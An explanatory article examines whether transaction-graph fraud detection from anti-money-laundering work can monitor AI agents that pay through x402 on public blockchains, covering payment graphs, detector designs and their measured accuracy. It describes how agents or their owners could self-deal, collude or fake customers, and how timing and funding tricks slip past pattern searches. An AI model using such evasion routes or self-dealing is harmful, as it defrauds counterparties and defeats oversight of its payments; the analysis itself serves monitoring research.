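# Can transaction-graph fraud detection monitor AI agents that pay and trade on public blockchains?

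## Background: payment graphs, public blockchains and software that pays

Transaction monitoring means searching payment records for signs of crime. Banks do it because the law requires them to report suspected money laundering, and specialist firms do the same for cryptocurrencies. The simplest checks test one payment at a time, for instance for whether it exceeds a threshold. Graph-based monitoring analyzes how payments connect. An analyst represents accounts as points and payments as arrows, then searches the graph for patterns that honest customers rarely produce, such as money that splits across many accounts and gathers again in one.

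AI agents have recently begun to make payments, as people and firms do. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as payments, without a person approving each one. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Agents differ in how much they decide for themselves. In *SoK*, a survey of agents that work with blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that only answer questions from those that carry out explicit commands and those that pursue a goal over many steps. Many agents pay on public blockchains, where anyone can download the payments and draw the graph. With bank accounts, only the banks and the authorities can do that, and each bank sees mainly its own customers. It therefore seems that transaction-graph fraud detection should work for agents too, and with better data than it has had before.

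### From a table of payments to a graph

Suppose that five accounts, A to E, make six payments in one week.

| Payment | Time | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:00 | A | B | $900 |
| 2 | 3 March, 09:20 | A | C | $850 |
| 3 | 3 March, 11:05 | B | D | $880 |
| 4 | 3 March, 11:40 | C | D | $830 |
| 5 | 4 March, 08:15 | D | A | $1,650 |
| 6 | 6 March, 14:00 | E | B | $40 |

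In the transaction graph, each account is a node and each payment is a directed edge, an arrow from payer to payee. Each edge carries an amount and a date, so we can write it as (*u*, *v*, *a*, *t*), meaning that *u* paid *v* the amount *a* at time *t*. If two accounts trade often, many edges connect them.

The graph contains the same information as the table, but some patterns are easier to see in it. Money goes from A to B and C, then from both to D, and returns to A within a day. Each node's net position is its receipts minus its payments. A is down $100, E is down $40, B and D are up $60 each, and C is up $20. These changes are small compared with the $5,110 that A, B, C and D paid out in total on 3 and 4 March.

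The timing of payments matters as much as their direction. If B had paid D at 08:00 on 3 March, an hour before A paid B, the drawing would look the same, but A's $900 could not have reached D through B. Even with the actual times, the graph doesn't show that B passed on A's money, because B may already have had $5,000 in the account. That is an inference, though often a good one, from two payments of similar size made two hours apart.

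### What a public blockchain records

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They group new transactions into blocks, link each block cryptographically to the previous one, and follow a shared procedure to agree on which block comes next, so no single party can alter past transactions unnoticed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) stresses three features that matter for monitoring: anyone can open an account and move funds without registering or identifying themselves, transfers are irreversible, and the ledger's contents are not confidential unless someone adds a mechanism to make them so.

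An account on a blockchain is an address, a string of characters that works as a pseudonym. Whoever holds the matching secret key controls the account. Making another address is free, so one person may have thousands. A company with thousands of customers may also use a single address.

Blockchains such as Ethereum store balances and programs called smart contracts, which the network's computers run when someone sends them a transaction. A stablecoin is a token that runs on such a contract and whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The contract for USDC, the stablecoin that agents use most, is essentially a list of addresses and balances. When someone pays in USDC, the contract lowers the payer's balance, raises the payee's, and logs both addresses and the amount. The transaction record also includes the time, the address that submitted the transaction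 and the network fee, known as gas.

Anyone can trace a token's whole path on a public ledger, but the ledger doesn't name the account holders. A bank knows its customers' names but can't follow their money after it moves to another bank.

### One x402 purchase, step by step

Agents mostly buy small things, such as a data lookup, a web page or a few seconds of computing. Card networks are poorly suited to such purchases. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average agent payment of $0.055. At the standard American online card rate they cite, 2.9% plus $0.30, the fee on that payment would be more than five times the price.

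x402 is a protocol for paying for web requests with stablecoins. Its name comes from a status code, "402 Payment Required", that the web's designers reserved long ago and that hardly anyone used. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, drove its development, and an x402 Foundation with roughly forty member organisations has been at work since July 2026, according to API Evangelist. x402's own documentation has the example of a weather service that charges $0.001 per request. Following the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, an agent buys a forecast like this:

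1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for that payment. No money moves yet.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server hands the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and posts them. The facilitator confirms that the signature and the terms match.
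6. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle.
7. The facilitator posts the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
8. The stablecoin's contract moves $0.001 from the agent's address to the seller's. This completed payment, as it stands on the ledger, is a settlement.
9. The server returns the forecast with a receipt.

A seller may check and post payments without a facilitator. According to x402's code repository, a client that already knows the terms can skip the opening request and the reply with the price.

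The signed authorisation lets a stranger safely submit someone else's payment. On Ethereum-type blockchains it usually follows Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, a standard for token contracts. The payer signs a message containing the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the payment is valid, and a random number called a nonce. Anyone may then submit the message. The contract rejects it if the time is wrong, if the payer has already used that nonce, or if the signature does not match the payer's address. Otherwise it marks the nonce as used, logs an event named AuthorizationUsed and moves the money. Changing the payee or the amount would invalidate the signature, so the facilitator can send the funds only to the address the seller named, as the specification *Exact Scheme* states.

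In this arrangement, the payer is the signer, whose address the contract logs. The address that submits the transaction belongs to the facilitator, who neither bought nor sold anything. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 280 days of x402 on Base, an Ethereum-type blockchain that Coinbase launched. They found 136.7 million settlements by 491,587 paying addresses, and 129 facilitator addresses submitted all the settlements. An analyst who mistook the submitter for the payer would draw a graph in which a few large hubs appear to pay everyone.

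### What stays off the ledger

Only two of the nine steps above, the posting and the transfer of the money, leave a record on the chain. That record contains the payer, payee, amount, token, time, nonce and submitter. The request, the quoted price, the facilitator's check and the forecast pass between private computers.

The ledger does not show what the agent bought or whether it received anything. Jin and colleagues examined problem reports in public software projects and found one program that kept finished work even though settlement had failed, and another that let a paid task run after the payment check without ever completing the payment. In both cases the seller did the work, but the blockchain has no record of the sale. A seller can also take the money and return an empty page, which leaves the same entry as an honest sale. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang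 and colleagues, 2026), lists this weak link between payment and service among the field's main unsolved problems.

Offers that don't lead to a purchase are also missing from the blockchain. If an agent asks four sellers for a price and buys from the cheapest, the blockchain records only that one payment. Even that purchase may have no entry of its own, because some sellers delay settlement and post payments in batches, an option described in the newer edition of Coinbase's *How x402 works*. The buyer also isn't necessarily an AI agent. Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure and documents x402 for its customers, describes the client as any entity that requests a paid resource, including an app operated by a person.

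The ledger does not label x402 payments, and other software uses the same kind of authorisation, so researchers have to identify them by a rule. Ling and colleagues started with every AuthorizationUsed event on Base in their study period, 140.3 million events worth $772 million in total, and kept those submitted by a known facilitator. This filter removed fewer than 3% of the events but 94% of the value, leaving $44.1 million. Counting every event would have overstated the value of x402 payments about seventeenfold. However, the filter also excludes any facilitator missing from the list, along with its customers.

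Different counting rules probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base alone in 30 days of summer 2026. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,390 across sixteen blockchains in a 157-day period that overlaps those 30 days. All the studies find that the payments are many and tiny (the median in *Anduin* is one cent), but it is much harder to determine how much of this traffic is real commerce.

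Researchers also have to choose which transfers to draw. Ramji and colleagues, who want to rate sellers, draw edges only from buyers to sellers, add up all payments between a pair into one weight, and split anyone who both buys and sells into two nodes. Money can never return to where it started in that graph, because every edge ends at a seller. Ling and colleagues want to know where the money goes, so they also include the ordinary token transfers that fill buyers' wallets and empty sellers'. Suppose the first four payments in the table of six were x402 purchases and D's payment to A was a plain transfer. A graph of x402 settlements alone would show money arriving at D and stopping there, and the loop would appear only if the analyst included the plain transfer.

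### Registries of agents, and other protocols

An address does not identify who or what controls it. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, is an attempt to supply some of that information. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The owner can also name a payment address, after proving control of it with a signature, which ties the agent to a node in the transaction graph. In the Reputation Registry, clients post scores for agents they have dealt with and may attach proof of an x402 payment. An agent's owner and appointed operators may not rate it, but Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that fake reviewers remain possible. The Validation Registry is meant for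 independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the launch on Ethereum to 29 January 2026 and reports that the Identity and Reputation registries were in use but that there was no working Validation Registry. Singh reports that its designers had withdrawn it for rework by September. The registries do not handle payments, and so far few reviews are linked to one. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements on three blockchains in which more than 98% of reviews had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

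x402 has company. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, deals with permission: the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy, and some other system moves the money. MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol, works by a similar exchange of quote and payment, and Ramji and colleagues put its volume at about $270,000 against $6.1 million for x402.

### Three suspicions

People who worry about agents paying one another tend to have one of three concerns, and the table of six payments can illustrate all three.

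Whether the loop is self-dealing depends on who controls the addresses. If one party controls A, B, C and D, that party is paying itself. A launderer might do this to hide where money came from, and a seller might do it to look popular. Ramji and colleagues note that paying an outsider costs the amount *w* plus the network fee *ε*, while paying one's own address costs only *ε*. If the four are strangers, the same arrows could be two purchases, two onward purchases and the repayment of a loan.

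Suppose B and C are rival suppliers, and A overpaid both because neither would undercut the other. Collusion here means that competitors maintain an outcome that harms others by threatening to punish any competitor that deviates. The table has no arrow between B and C, and they can collude without one. Any evidence would be in their prices and in how each responds when the other changes its price.

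A pyramid-like scheme pays earlier participants mainly with money from later ones. Suppose D sells places in a scheme that A joined months ago. B and C join on 3 March, and D then pays A's "earnings" out of their entry fees. The parties may be independent and the payments made openly. The test is whether D has any other income, and whether the payouts would stop if people stopped joining.

A detector built for one of these schemes will not work for the others. Merging addresses that share an owner helps find self-dealing but does not reveal an agreement between two separately owned firms. A search for loops can miss a pyramid because most of those who join last get nothing back.

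### Precision, recall and the question

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 addresses, of which 20 take part in self-dealing. It flags 30 addresses, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged addresses that are self-dealing, or 15 out of 30 (50%). Recall is the share of self-dealing addresses that are flagged, or 15 out of 20 (75%). Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a monitor that flags all 1,000 addresses has a recall of 100% but a precision of 2%.

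Both calculations require knowing which 20 addresses were fraudulent. A bank can slowly learn some of this from investigations and court cases. Ling and colleagues point out that no reliably labelled set of genuine and fake payments exists for x402. A monitor can therefore report how many agents it flagged, but no one can work out how often it was right.

Given a complete and accurate record of who paid whom, how much and when, what can an observer infer about conduct from the payments alone?

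## Money mules and layering: how graph detection works

To catch money laundering, which disguises the source of criminal money, banks and researchers developed most methods for inferring behavior from payments. Before applying these methods to AI agents, we need to know what the methods are designed to detect and how often they detect it.

### Placement, layering and integration

Money laundering has three stages. In placement, criminals get illicit money into the financial system, for example by paying cash from drug sales into a bank account. In layering, they move it through many transfers to hide its source. In integration, they spend it in the ordinary economy, for example on property or on wages at a business they own. Payment graphs help mainly with layering, because cash handovers leave no payment record and buying a flat with laundered money looks like any other flat purchase.

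A money mule is a person or account that receives illicit money and passes it on for someone else, usually for a cut. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026), a study from ING Bank and Eindhoven University of Technology, classifies accounts by their place in the flow of laundered money. The money starts in dispenser accounts, moves through passthrough accounts and ends in sink accounts. A mule's account is a dispenser if the mule deposits cash and sends it on, and a passthrough if the mule receives a transfer and forwards it.

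### What one bank sees

Suppose a launderer owns accounts S and T and has recruited four mules, M1 to M4, each at a different bank. The launderer moves $12,000 in a day, and each mule keeps $100.

| Mule | S pays the mule | Amount | The mule pays T | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10:00 | $2,900 | 11:10 | $2,800 |
| M2 | 10:05 | $3,050 | 12:40 | $2,950 |
| M3 | 10:12 | $2,980 | 13:05 | $2,880 |
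| M4 | 10:20 | $3,070 | 15:30 | $2,970 |

M1's bank sees $2,900 arrive and $2,800 leave 70 minutes later. M1 may have sold a motorcycle and repaid a loan. The bank has no record of S paying three other people that morning, or of those three also paying T. Someone with records of all eight payments can see that S paid four people and that all four paid T.

Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, used AMLworld, their simulator of bank payments, to measure how much detection improves when banks share information. They compared three arrangements for the 30 busiest simulated banks. In the first, each bank trained a detector on its own payments. In the second, the banks trained a common detector but kept their transaction graphs private. In the third, they pooled their graphs as well. Sharing the detector generally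 helped, and sharing the graphs helped considerably more.

Simulations by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, support the same conclusion, but the size of the gain varies. In Project Aurora, BIS found that network analysis could detect up to three times as much complex laundering as rules applied bank by bank, with up to 80% fewer false positives. *Project Hertha* later tested how much a payment system's operator could add to its member banks' own monitoring. With the operator's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts and were 26% better at detecting patterns of crime they had not seen before.

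Anyone can see the full payment graph of a public blockchain, but that graph covers only one chain. *UniDetect* (Miao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that nearly 20% of complex illicit cases now span more than ten blockchains. Its detector uses a language model to summarize each account's activity in the same form for every chain, then combines the summaries with the payment graph. It found over 94% of the fraudulent accounts on chains absent from its training data. That figure is the detector's recall, which doesn't measure how many honest accounts it flagged.

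### AMLworld and its eight patterns

Real bank data are secret, and their labels are poor because most laundering goes undetected. Altman and colleagues therefore simulated an economy in which people and companies earn wages, buy supplies, draw pensions and own one another's shares. Some are criminals, whose income comes from nine sources, such as smuggling, extortion and embezzlement. The simulator tracks every illicit dollar. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B pays C $50 of it and C pays D $25, it labels all three payments as laundering.

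The largest of the six released datasets has 180 million transactions over 97 days, of which 1 in 807 is laundering. Its counterpart with less laundering has 176 million transactions, of which 1 in 1,750 is laundering.

The simulated launderers use eight patterns, which Altman and colleagues took from an earlier simulator called AMLSim. All eight also occur in honest business, as the right-hand column illustrates.

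| Pattern | Definition | An innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays at least two others | An employer pays wages |
| Fan-in | At least two accounts pay the same one | Customers pay a shop |
| Gather-scatter | One account has both a fan-in and a fan-out | A shop takes payments and pays its suppliers |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same final account | An employer's staff rent from one landlord |
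| Simple cycle | A chain of payments returns to its start and visits no other account twice | A baker pays a miller, who pays a mechanic, who buys bread |
| Random | A chain of payments wanders between accounts and doesn't return | A tenant pays a landlord, who pays a plumber |
| Bipartite | A set of accounts pays into a second set | Households pay the same water and power companies |
| Stack | A bipartite pattern with a further layer | Shops pay wholesalers, who pay manufacturers |

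The payments through the four mules form a scatter-gather pattern, with S as the source, M1 to M4 as intermediaries and T as the final account. In AMLworld, the launderer owns or controls every account in a pattern, sometimes through shell companies. This control is an assumption built into the simulator, whereas a detector's input contains only the payments.

Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, acknowledge that such patterns are generic and common among innocent transactions. AMLgentex, a newer simulator from researchers at AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, gives fan-ins and fan-outs to honest customers as well as to launderers (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025, *AMLGENTEX*). In their test data, 98% of a normal account's neighbours are also normal, but only 52% of a launderer's neighbours are launderers,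 so an account's neighbours are weak evidence that it is laundering money. When the researchers required detectors to find at least 60% of the laundering accounts, average precision was only about 15%, even with every bank's data pooled and 60% of the accounts labelled.

### Threshold rules and pattern search

Most banks begin with rules that describe a scenario and set a threshold, such as "alert if an account receives more than $10,000 in a day". An analyst reviews each alert. None of the four mules would trigger this rule. T would, because it received $11,600, but so would someone who had just sold a car for the same amount. Tariq and Hassani cite an estimate that 95% of automatic alerts are false, and Östman and colleagues cite a range of 90–98%.

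Software can instead search for the patterns directly. *Graph Feature Preprocessor* (Blanuša, Cravero Baraja and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps recent payments in memory and, as each new payment arrives, checks whether it completes a pattern. In the paper's AMLworld tests, the program used a six-hour window for scatter-gathers and a one-day window for the other patterns.

When M2 pays T at 12:40, the program makes three lists from the preceding six hours:

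1. Everyone who paid M2, which is only S.
2. Everyone S paid, which is M1, M2, M3 and M4.
3. Everyone who paid T, which is M1 and M2.

M1 and M2 are on both the second and third lists, so the program reports a scatter-gather with two intermediaries. M3's payment at 13:05 raises the count to three, and M4's at 15:30 raises it to four.

If M4 had waited until 17:00, the window would have started at 11:00 and excluded S's payments, so M4's payment would not have completed a pattern. Four mules who all waited until evening would have escaped detection. A longer window would catch them, but it would also catch more honest customers whose payments match the pattern by coincidence, and the search would take longer.

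The scatter-gather search also doesn't check the order of the payments, so a mule who paid T before receiving anything from S would count as an intermediary. For cycles, the program has a stricter search that requires the payments to be in time order.

### Graph features and boosted trees

Honest customers produce the same patterns, so Blanuša and colleagues treat a match as one clue among many. Their program adds columns to the payment table. The row for M4's payment to T would record the amount ($2,970), the number of accounts that paid T (four), the total T received ($11,600) and the number of scatter-gathers with four intermediaries that include the payment (one).

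A second program classifies each row using gradient-boosted decision trees trained on payments already labelled as honest or laundering. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the payee received money from more than three accounts. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

Researchers usually score such detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

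F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The monitor described earlier, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, has an F1 of 60%. A monitor that flags every address has an F1 of about 4%.

Blanuša and colleagues tested one boosted-tree model on AMLworld's small dataset with more laundering. The model had an F1 of 21.3% when it used only the basic details of each payment. Adding the number of accounts that each party pays and receives from raised F1 by about 30 points, to 50.9%. Adding cycles and scatter-gather patterns then raised it by about four points, to 54.7%, and adding statistics about each account's amounts and timing raised it to 62.9%.

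Even these scores may overstate how well the method would detect real launderers, who don't have to follow the simulator's patterns. Egressy and colleagues point out that the hand-made features align perfectly with the patterns the simulator uses to create laundering.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network learns its own features. It stores a list of numbers, called a state, for each account and updates the states in rounds of message passing. In each round, the network sends every account's state along its outgoing payments, combines the states that arrive at each account, and uses the result and the account's old state to compute its new state.

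In a simple example of one round, each state is a single number that starts at 1, and the new state is the old state plus the sum of the incoming messages.

| Account | State at the start | Incoming messages | State after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | none | 1 |
| Each of M1 to M4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 |

In a second round T rises to 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13. Without the payments to the mules, their states would have stayed at 1 and T would have reached only 9. So after two rounds T's state reflects payments two steps away, even though S never paid T directly. Real networks use dozens of numbers per account, include each payment's amount and date in the messages, and learn from labelled examples how to combine them. A final step uses the states of the payer and payee to estimate the probability that a payment is laundering.

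This plain version has three blind spots, which Egressy and colleagues fix one at a time.

Messages travel only from payer to payee, so S's state is still 1 after paying four accounts, the same as if it had paid nobody. In tests on random graphs, a standard network called GIN had an F1 score of 43.6% at the simple task of identifying accounts by their number of outgoing payments. Adding a separate set of messages that travel backwards, from payee to payer, raised the score to 99.1%.

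Parallel payments are another problem. Suppose M1 had paid T four times and the other mules had paid nothing. T would still receive four messages of 1 and reach 5 after the first round, so one repeat customer would look like four separate payers. Numbering each account's counterparties and attaching the number to every payment fixes this, so that four payments from M1 all carry the same number.

Cycles are harder to detect. Suppose three accounts pay one another in a ring, and six others form a larger ring. Every account has one payer and one payee, so every state goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and the network can't distinguish the rings however many rounds it runs. Marking one account in each ring lets the network tell them apart, because the mark returns to that account after three rounds in the small ring and six in the large one.

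Marking alone works for cycles of two or three accounts but not for longer ones. If A and B pay each other back and forth, A's mark returns to A after four rounds, just as it would in a four-account cycle. With marking alone, GIN's F1 on four-account cycles was 53.1%. With all three changes, it was 97.5% on those cycles and 97.4% on scatter-gathers. Egressy and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently powerful network with all three changes can detect any directed pattern, because together the changes let the network give every account near the marked one its own label.

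The same three changes also helped with the different task of recognising laundering. They raised GIN's F1 from 28.7% to 57.2% on the small AMLworld dataset with more laundering, but almost none of the gain came from the marks that help to find cycles. The networks in this test ran only two rounds, so they could not have found longer cycles even with the marks.

### From the 2023 baselines to 2026

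The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on four AMLworld datasets. The small datasets cover 10 days and the medium ones cover 16. The first three rows are the now outdated baselines that Altman and colleagues published with the data in 2023. PNA is a graph neural network that combines messages in several ways at once, and XGBoost is a boosted-tree program.

| Method | Source | Small, more laundering | Small, less laundering | Medium, more laundering | Medium, less laundering |
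|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Altman and colleagues | 28.7 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 3.9 |
| PNA | Altman and colleagues | 56.8 | 16.5 | 59.7 | 27.7 |
| Graph features and XGBoost | Altman and colleagues | 63.2 | 27.3 | 65.7 | 28.2 |
| PNA with the three changes and updated payment states | Egressy and colleagues | 68.2 | 33.1 | 66.5 | 36.1 |
| ExSTraQt | Tariq and Hassani | 78.9 | 42.7 | 80.7 | 47.7 |

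ExSTraQt, ING Bank's April 2026 method, returns to hand-made features and boosted trees. It first groups accounts into communities that deal mainly with one another. The strength of the tie between a payer and a payee is the sum of two shares, the share of the payer's total outgoing money that went to the payee and the share of the payee's total incoming money that came from the payer. Of the $12,000 S sent, $2,900 (24%) went to M1, which received nothing else, so the tie is 0.24 + 1.00 = 1.24. If a launderer tried to weaken the tie by routing the money through a busy company that receives millions, the second share would shrink to almost nothing, but the first would stay at 0.24.

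ExSTraQt then estimates, for each account, how much of the money arriving or leaving travels onwards, over how many steps and to how many accounts. It adds statistics about the account's community and a score for how unusual the account is. Tariq and Hassani ran it on a laptop. They propose it as a second filter to sort the alerts a bank's rules have already raised, and argue that banks don't need an answer in real time because regulators give them weeks to file a report. The delay matters more on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse the transfer.

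ExSTraQt still misses most laundering where laundering is rarest. On the large dataset with a laundering rate of 1 in 1,750, it flagged only 26.1% of the laundering payments (its recall). Its F1 was 38.3%, which together with the recall implies that roughly 70% of the payments it flagged were laundering (its precision).

This is partly because much of the laundering has no distinctive pattern. In that dataset, only 19,461 of the 100,604 laundering transactions belong to the eight patterns. Most of the rest are integration transactions, disguised as payroll or purchases of company supplies. Egressy and colleagues found that their networks identified most of the laundering that fit a pattern, but that isolated illicit payments were very difficult to catch.

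All these scores come from simulated bank data. Tariq and Hassani also tested ExSTraQt on real data, but these were Ethereum payments involving known phishing accounts, not payments by ING's customers. ExSTraQt's F1 score on the Ethereum data was 67.0%.

The F1 score was much lower on data from a real bank. *Beyond Single Transactions* (Han, Min and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented D-EMAML and tested it on 4.5 billion transactions from an unnamed bank, about 1 in 5,000 of them labelled as anomalous. D-EMAML's F1 was 18.6% on the bank's data and 26.4% on an AMLworld dataset of about five million transactions, still far below ExSTraQt's scores.

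D-EMAML analyzes payments in pairs. S's payment to M1 and M1's payment to T form one pair, and S's payments to M1 and M2 form another. The method sorts pairs by shape and by the time between the payments, links pairs that share a payment, and runs a graph neural network on the result. The network estimates whether neither, one or both of the payments in each pair are laundering. A payment's score is the average of the estimates for all the pairs that contain it.

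The low scores partly reflect a stricter test. Han and colleagues did not give their models features precomputed from the entire dataset, because they consider this unrealistic. Under their conditions, the plain GIN network scored 10.8% on AMLworld, compared with 28.7% in the 2023 baselines for a dataset of similar size. D-EMAML beat every method they tested with it, but its score can't fairly be compared with ExSTraQt's. Still, 18.6% is the only result here from a bank's actual customers, so it is a better guide to practice than 80% in a simulation.

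### Following money from a known theft

Investigators often start from a reported theft and then follow the stolen money. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well AI agents can do this investigative work, using 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum.

An agent begins with an average of 14 transfers known to belong to the case. It can look up the transfers of any address, inspect a transaction, or request likely swaps, splits and mergers of funds. After up to 50 rounds, it submits a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the case, and Fu and colleagues compare the list with annotations from earlier investigations.

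With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent's precision averaged 80.8% and its recall 59.7%. In the theft from Vulcan Forged, it started from nine transfers and followed the stolen tokens through an exchange into another currency. It submitted 712 transfers, all correct. It left out some payments because the stolen money had mixed with money from elsewhere and it couldn't confirm the connection.

The agent failed in two ways that the averages obscure. Its recall was below 2% in the three largest cases (Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit), each with over 48,000 relevant transfers. It retrieved fewer than 2.5% of those transfers before stopping, so a larger budget might help. In the Bitpoint case, where only 0.7% of the recorded transfers were relevant, it found 94% of the relevant ones, but only 49 of the 648 transfers it listed were correct.

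Someone monitoring payments between AI agents would usually lack such a starting point. A seller that buys from itself, unlike the victim of a theft, has no reason to report the transaction.

### What counts as normal

Recent detectors rely on assumptions about ordinary payments, the first of which is that illicit payments are rare. ExSTraQt scores how unusual each account is with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and measures how quickly each account ends up alone. Accounts that resemble few others end up alone sooner and are scored as more unusual. If most sellers in a young market were paying themselves, the honest sellers would be scored as unusual.

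A trained detector can fail when the amount of laundering changes even moderately. Altman and colleagues trained boosted trees on the small AMLworld dataset with more laundering and applied them unchanged to the small one with less. F1 was close to zero, but the same experiment on the medium datasets gave an F1 above 30%. A detector may therefore still work on a new population, but not reliably.

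The synthetic datasets also model honest customers on people and firms. Altman and colleagues checked the number of payments per account against US Federal Reserve figures and took salaries and pensions from tax data. AMLgentex bases incomes on Swedish statistics by age. An AI agent has no payday, pension or rent, and the typical x402 payment is about a cent. A detector trained on bank customers would classify nearly every agent as unusual, whatever the agent was doing. Training a new detector on agents would require labelled examples, which x402 still lacks.

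Finally, graph detection assumes that passing money on quickly is unusual, as it is for people. Few people receive $2,900 and send $2,800 to a stranger within the hour. Even launderers may wait longer than that. In AMLworld, laundering was most common among pairs of payments 16 to 64 hours apart. When Han and colleagues limited D-EMAML to pairs less than 16 hours apart, its F1 was 7.9%, and it reached 26.4% only when they allowed gaps of about five days.

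AI agents can spend money as soon as they receive it. One that sells market reports may receive ten cents, pay three data suppliers two cents each and deliver the report within seconds. Its account then resembles a money mule's, because most of the money that arrives leaves almost at once and a small margin stays behind.

The scatter-gather is just as ordinary among agents. Suppose a firm gives twenty agents $5 each from a single wallet, and all twenty buy forecasts from the same weather service. The firm's wallet takes the place of S, the agents take the place of the mules, and the weather service takes the place of T. If the analyst includes the transfers that fund the agents, the pattern search will report a scatter-gather as soon as the second agent buys a forecast. The launderer owned both S and T, while the firm and the weather service are unrelated, but the pattern of payments doesn't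 show that difference.

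## Who is behind an address: shared control, AI agents and scripts

The same scatter-gather pattern would be self-dealing if the weather service had funded the twenty agents that buy its forecasts. An analyst therefore needs to know which addresses the same party controls, and the usual clue is where each address's first funds came from.

### Four roles behind one address

Suppose Dana, a florist, pays a wallet company for an agent that buys a weather forecast whenever rain might delay deliveries. Dana is the principal, who pays for the forecasts and receives them. The software is a program built on an AI model. The wallet company runs the account and is also the key holder, because it stores the secret key. All of this appears on the ledger as one address that occasionally pays a weather service $0.001.

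Other arrangements would leave the same entries.

| Arrangement | Key holder | Principal | Software | Wallet firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana rents an agent | The wallet company | Dana | AI agent | The wallet company |
| Dana writes a program that buys a forecast on rainy mornings | Dana | Dana | Script | None |
| Dana taps "buy" in a phone app | Dana | Dana | Ordinary app | The app's maker |
| The weather service poses as a customer | The weather service | The weather service | Script or AI agent | None |

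"Control" can refer to either of the first two roles. The key holder has the technical power to move the money, while the principal decides what it is for and gains or loses by it. A custodial wallet company keeps its customers' keys and could sign for all of them at once, so their addresses share a key holder, but they don't share a principal. Self-dealing requires a common principal, because otherwise the money leaves the party that spent it.

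Several parties can also hold keys to one address. A plain Ethereum account has a single key and no way to delegate signing, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains, but newer account types are programmable, so an owner can let an agent sign with its own key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes wallets that come with a managed agent for the user to instruct, and notes that agents use existing blockchains much as people and ordinary programs do. Allen and colleagues object to the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking anyone, but whoever administers the agent's server can still shut it down, and the ledger does not record that person either.

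The ERC-8004 registries provide only some of this information. Jin and colleagues point out that one address may own an agent's registration while another makes its payments. They looked up 746 registered agents and found only 605 distinct wallets. If several agents name the same wallet, a payment to it doesn't show which of them earned it. Payments through an escrow, which holds the buyer's money until the work is done, are even harder to assign. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 x402 payments that reviewers on Base had cited as proof of a purchase, and 668 had gone to the same escrow contract. The contract later paid the sellers at addresses that matched none of the wallets in the registry.

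### Linking addresses by first funder

A new address on an Ethereum-type blockchain is empty. It normally needs some ether, which pays Ethereum's transaction fees, before it can submit its own transactions. Someone who wants a hundred new addresses will often fund them all from an existing one, and those transfers stay on the ledger.

Analysts developed this clue for airdrops, in which a blockchain project gives free tokens to its early users. One person posing as a hundred users can collect a hundred shares. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* defines such accounts on Arbitrum, an Ethereum-type blockchain, as those whose controller makes it falsely appear that they belong to many entities.

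Suppose that five addresses, P1 to P5, have all bought from the same seller. An analyst traces their first ether and gets this tree, in which each address hangs below its first funder:

```
X (an exchange)
├── F
│   ├── P1
│   ├── P2
│   └── P3
│       └── P4
└── G
    └── P5
```

The procedure has five steps.

1. For each buyer, find the earliest incoming transfer of ether and note the sender. For P1, P2 and P3 it is F, for P4 it is P3, and for P5 it is G.
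2. Do the same for the senders. F and G both got their first ether from X.
3. Draw an arrow from each funder to each address it funded. An address has only one first funder, so the arrows never merge.
4. Compare the funders with a list of known services. X is an exchange, so remove it.
5. Group the addresses that remain connected. F, P1, P2, P3 and P4 form one group, and G and P5 form another.

The seller appeared to have five customers but may have only two. If F is the seller's own address, four of the five purchases are probably self-dealing.

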